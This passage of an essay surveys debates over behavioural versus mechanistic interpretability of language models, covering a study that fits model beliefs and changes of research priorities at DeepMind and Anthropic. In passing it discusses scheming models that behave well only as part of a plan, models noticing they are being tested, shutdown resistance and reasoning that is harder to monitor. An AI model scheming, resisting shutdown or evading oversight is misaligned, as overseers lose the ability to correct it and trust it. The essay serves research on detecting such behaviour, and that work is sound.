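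Friedman and Duede are right that a probe tested in one context can't distinguish belief from acceptance. But researchers can also run a probe on prompts with different stakes. Behaviour in varied contexts isn't easy to interpret either. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a mushroom is edible might bet a pound on it and still refuse to eat it. Their belief is the same in both cases, but eating the mushroom requires more confidence. To detect acceptance from behaviour, researchers have to separate how likely a model takes something to be from how much confidence it requires before acting.

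### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, developed a way to separate them. They gave models 500 cases in each of three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they asked for 16 separate responses, of which three were probability judgements and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

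Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. A prompt might tell the model to act if the probability is above a given threshold, state how much worse one kind of error is than the other, or offer a bet. Suppose a bet wins r points if the event happens and loses one point otherwise. If z is the probability of the event, the bet is worth taking when

r × z > 1 − z, or z > 1 / (r + 1).

With r = 4, for example, the threshold is 20 per cent. The same threshold applies if missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm. A model that acts on a single estimate of z should therefore make the same choice under all three descriptions.

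Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each decision prompt they fitted

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability q is log(q / (1 − q)), and β has to be positive. The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of z equals −α/β, so this value gives its actual threshold. The restriction to such simple curves is important, because with sufficiently flexible ones a single number could encode almost any pattern of answers.

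The researchers then used some of a model's answers to infer z and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered a pair of responses correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They stayed accurate for a description of the decision, or a whole subject, that the researchers had left out when fitting the curves. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

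These results bear on acceptance, although Smolin and Wilder weren't testing for it. If a model had a state that grew stronger as the stakes rose and added some amount c to the log-odds of z, its fitted threshold would differ from the instructed one by c on the log-odds scale. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, had fitted thresholds close to the instructed ones under all three descriptions. It behaved as if it had one estimate and changed only its threshold, which is how a belief should work. Weaker models often required more confidence when the prompt described the decision as a bet, which could reflect acceptance, caution about bets, or a failure to follow the instruction. Points in a prompt are also much milder stakes than a model might meet in real use.

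Smolin and Wilder used only outputs, so their study doesn't show whether or where the model stores a belief. The model could estimate the probability once and use that estimate for every decision, or it could work out each answer afresh from the same facts about the patient. In either case, a single number would predict its answers.

The researchers also tested whether the belief is a property of the model or of a single conversation. They had two models reason about each case several times, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A thought log that covered only the weights would therefore omit much of what determines the answer in a particular conversation.

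### Could internal evidence be beside the point?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Friedman and Duede, arguing that mechanistic findings are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a system's mental states. According to Friedman and Duede's summary, they imagine a module, named after Chomsky, that constrains what the brain does without being directly involved in its neural circuitry. Recording neurons would never reveal the module, but an explanation of the brain's behaviour would have to include it.

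This thought experiment is less persuasive for a language model, because the weights and the input alone fix the probability of every token. Something outside the network, such as a word filter, can still constrain the final answer, and a rule that governs the network might be visible only in large patterns of activity. The thought experiment therefore supports looking beyond individual components, but it is a weak reason to ignore internals.

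Cappelen and Dever also defend the view that language models have desires, using a list of typical features of desire. Something that wants an outcome tends to act in ways it believes will bring that outcome about, to notice information relevant to the outcome, and to believe the outcome is good. A system needs enough of these features, but not all of them, to count as having desires. Several of them are easier to check by watching what a system does in different situations than by reading its activations.

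How much internal evidence matters also depends on what a belief is. On the interpretationist view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder's results are then almost direct evidence of belief, and evidence about mechanism is optional. On the representationalist view, a belief is an internal state that carries information and helps cause behaviour. Good predictions are then only indirect evidence, because they don't establish that such a state exists.

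### Is there a short explanation to find?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a different argument, based on size, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that people can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a terabyte could be compressed a billionfold into a kilobyte without losing anything important, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model to begin with.

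They also worry about what a summary leaves out. Much of a model's capacity may be used to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and safety problems often arise in those cases. A simple explanation could therefore be accurate about ordinary behaviour but useless for understanding the failures that matter most.

The argument about size is convincing for a complete explanation of a model, but much less so for an explanation of one behaviour. A telephone directory contains millions of digits, but one sentence can explain how people use it. A researcher might likewise explain how a model retrieves a capital city without listing the capitals. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 also have a short description that covers many weights. Some behaviours may not come from a procedure that can be described so briefly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain explanations that people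 can understand, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott regard this as an unproven assumption.

The point about unusual cases applies to behavioural evaluation too, since an average score can hide a rare disaster.

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare models to the weather, which forecasters predict without tracking individual molecules. Ari Holtzman and colleagues also recommend studying generative models as complex systems, and they doubt that existing methods for studying a model's internals will reveal behaviours that emerge only in the system as a whole. They would describe behaviour in broader units than a response to one prompt. For example, "refuses dangerous requests" covers many prompts.

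Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Another example is a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded most strongly to other kinds when researchers tried a different dataset.

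As an alternative, they favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. This is "top-down" in that it starts from a high-level property, but it isn't purely behavioural because it requires access to activations. Anthropic's most effective intervention on Sonnet 4.5 was of this kind, using a direction made from a pair of contrasting prompts. That result supports the preference for coarser methods, and it also shows that internal evidence can be useful without a detailed account of the mechanism.

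### What can the internals add?

Behavioural methods cannot easily distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same outputs. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of a model that may be scheming, meaning that it behaves well only as part of a plan to do something else later. In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger lets a programmer pause the program and see what it is doing, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

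Behavioural tests also require someone to think of a hypothesis first, whereas looking inside a network can suggest one. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a project that used sparse autoencoders to study why language models make up facts. The researchers came across features that seemed to show whether the model had information about the person or thing in the prompt. They tested this by steering with the features and checking whether behaviour changed. Steering could make a model invent an answer where it would normally have answered that it didn't know, or answer that it didn't know something simple.

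Tools that translate activations into text may also help with this kind of search. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave such a tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool and could succeed without the model's training data. That is more encouraging than the results from *AuditBench*, where black-box tools did best. But the tool's output can include made-up details, so the team checked its findings with independent methods.

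### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully explain how networks work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say this was mainly because models now show behaviour worth investigating directly, such as recognising when they are being tested, and because the more ambitious work had made disappointing progress. They also say that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools.

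The team's experience with sparse autoencoders influenced the decision. They had spent much of 2024 on these, partly trying to improve the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but found it hard to tell what a better score on that measure meant. They learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on the features would generalise better to new kinds of data, and found it mostly false. Earlier in 2025 the team had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott overstate this as a move away from mechanistic interpretability in general, since the team continued to work with models' internals.

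The team now recommends choosing a task where researchers can measure success, such as finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving. It also recommends starting with the methods that take the least effort, including prompting and reading the model's reasoning. Nanda, Engels and colleagues no longer think internal methods are inherently more rigorous than behavioural ones. Their investigation of shutdown resistance, for instance, needed only behavioural methods. They are also wary of research on toy models and GPT-2 small unless there is a convincing argument that the results will matter for modern systems.

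Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes a model's cognition at other levels of abstraction.

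The two teams' reasons differ. DeepMind's team found that behavioural methods often worked surprisingly well. Lindsey expects these methods to work less well as models improve, because more of the models' thinking may not appear in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents such as the attacks on real systems, where it often needs to know what the model was "thinking". Anthropic's new plan moves away from complete explanations but makes reading activations more urgent.

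### The case for continuing with the ambitious programme

Gao argues that the ambitious programme of fully understanding AI systems is still viable. One reason he wants full understanding is that it can distinguish hypotheses that behavioural evidence can't tell apart. Another is that future systems may be very different from current ones. A developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail, whereas one who found it by trial and error may get no warning.

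As evidence of progress, Gao compares the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small with circuits from his team's sparse networks. The older circuit has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and doesn't cover the MLP blocks. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new networks to be interpretable instead of explaining an existing one. He also says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest existing measures. He takes this as a sign that the field has a clear way to measure progress, but it also shows how far the field is from its goal.

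A commenter on Gao's post objects that full understanding is unattainable because a person can't hold in mind all the detail that a model has absorbed from the world. Looking up only the relevant detail for each question doesn't solve the problem, because one would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter also asks what would still make the aim ambitious if it is only to be more reliable than other methods.

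Cammarata offers a partial reply in his essay on neurons. He thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part one cares about, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He would therefore map the neurons first and look for deception afterwards, whereas representation engineers start by looking for a direction for deception. He also proposes that AI agents run the experiments in bulk. He raises the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls it highly speculative. thezvi agrees that the findings are important, but sees no evidence in them that interpretability will soon be solved.

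Others would use an AI system to understand the network. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an assistant on a task that should require knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting its behaviour from its activations. In one design, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses only that list to answer people's questions. No person has to remember the whole explanation, but people do have to trust the assistant. An assistant rewarded for predictions could rely on by-products that don't cause the behaviour, like the predictive attention heads in the question-forming networks. Rewarding it for predicting the results of interventions, which is also part of the proposal, would be a better safeguard.

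### Where do the positions really conflict?

Krakauer's argument is about the order of research, and researchers disagree about that less than the titles of their papers suggest. Smolin and Wilder describe their method as a way to specify a behaviour so that other researchers could then look for its mechanism. Nanda, Engels and colleagues start from behaviour in most of their examples, but the features for familiar names were found by looking inside the model first. Researchers can start from behaviour or from mechanism, provided they eventually test what they find against behaviour.

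The philosophical disagreement about belief often makes little practical difference. Suppose two models answer the same 16 prompts about each patient, and their answers always match. One computes a single estimate of the patient's risk and uses it for every answer. The other has a separate procedure for each prompt, and the procedures happen to agree. An interpretationist would say that both models have the belief, while a representationalist might credit only the first. We can predict the models' answers to those prompts without settling who is right. But even an interpretationist would want to look inside the models before correcting a mistake, because one edit to the shared estimate would change every answer in the first model, while the second might need 16 edits.

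The sharpest disagreement is over whether a complete explanation is possible and whether anyone should spend years looking for one. Explaining a known behaviour rarely requires completeness, as the shutdown and evaluation-awareness studies show. Ruling out any hidden dangerous behaviour might well require it, so Gao thinks a complete explanation is worth trying for despite the risk of failure. He concedes that it may be impossible. DeepMind's team can't rule out success, but it wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and it particularly values results that would help if human-level AI arrives in two to five. People who expect human-level AI to take much longer have more reason to attempt a complete explanation.
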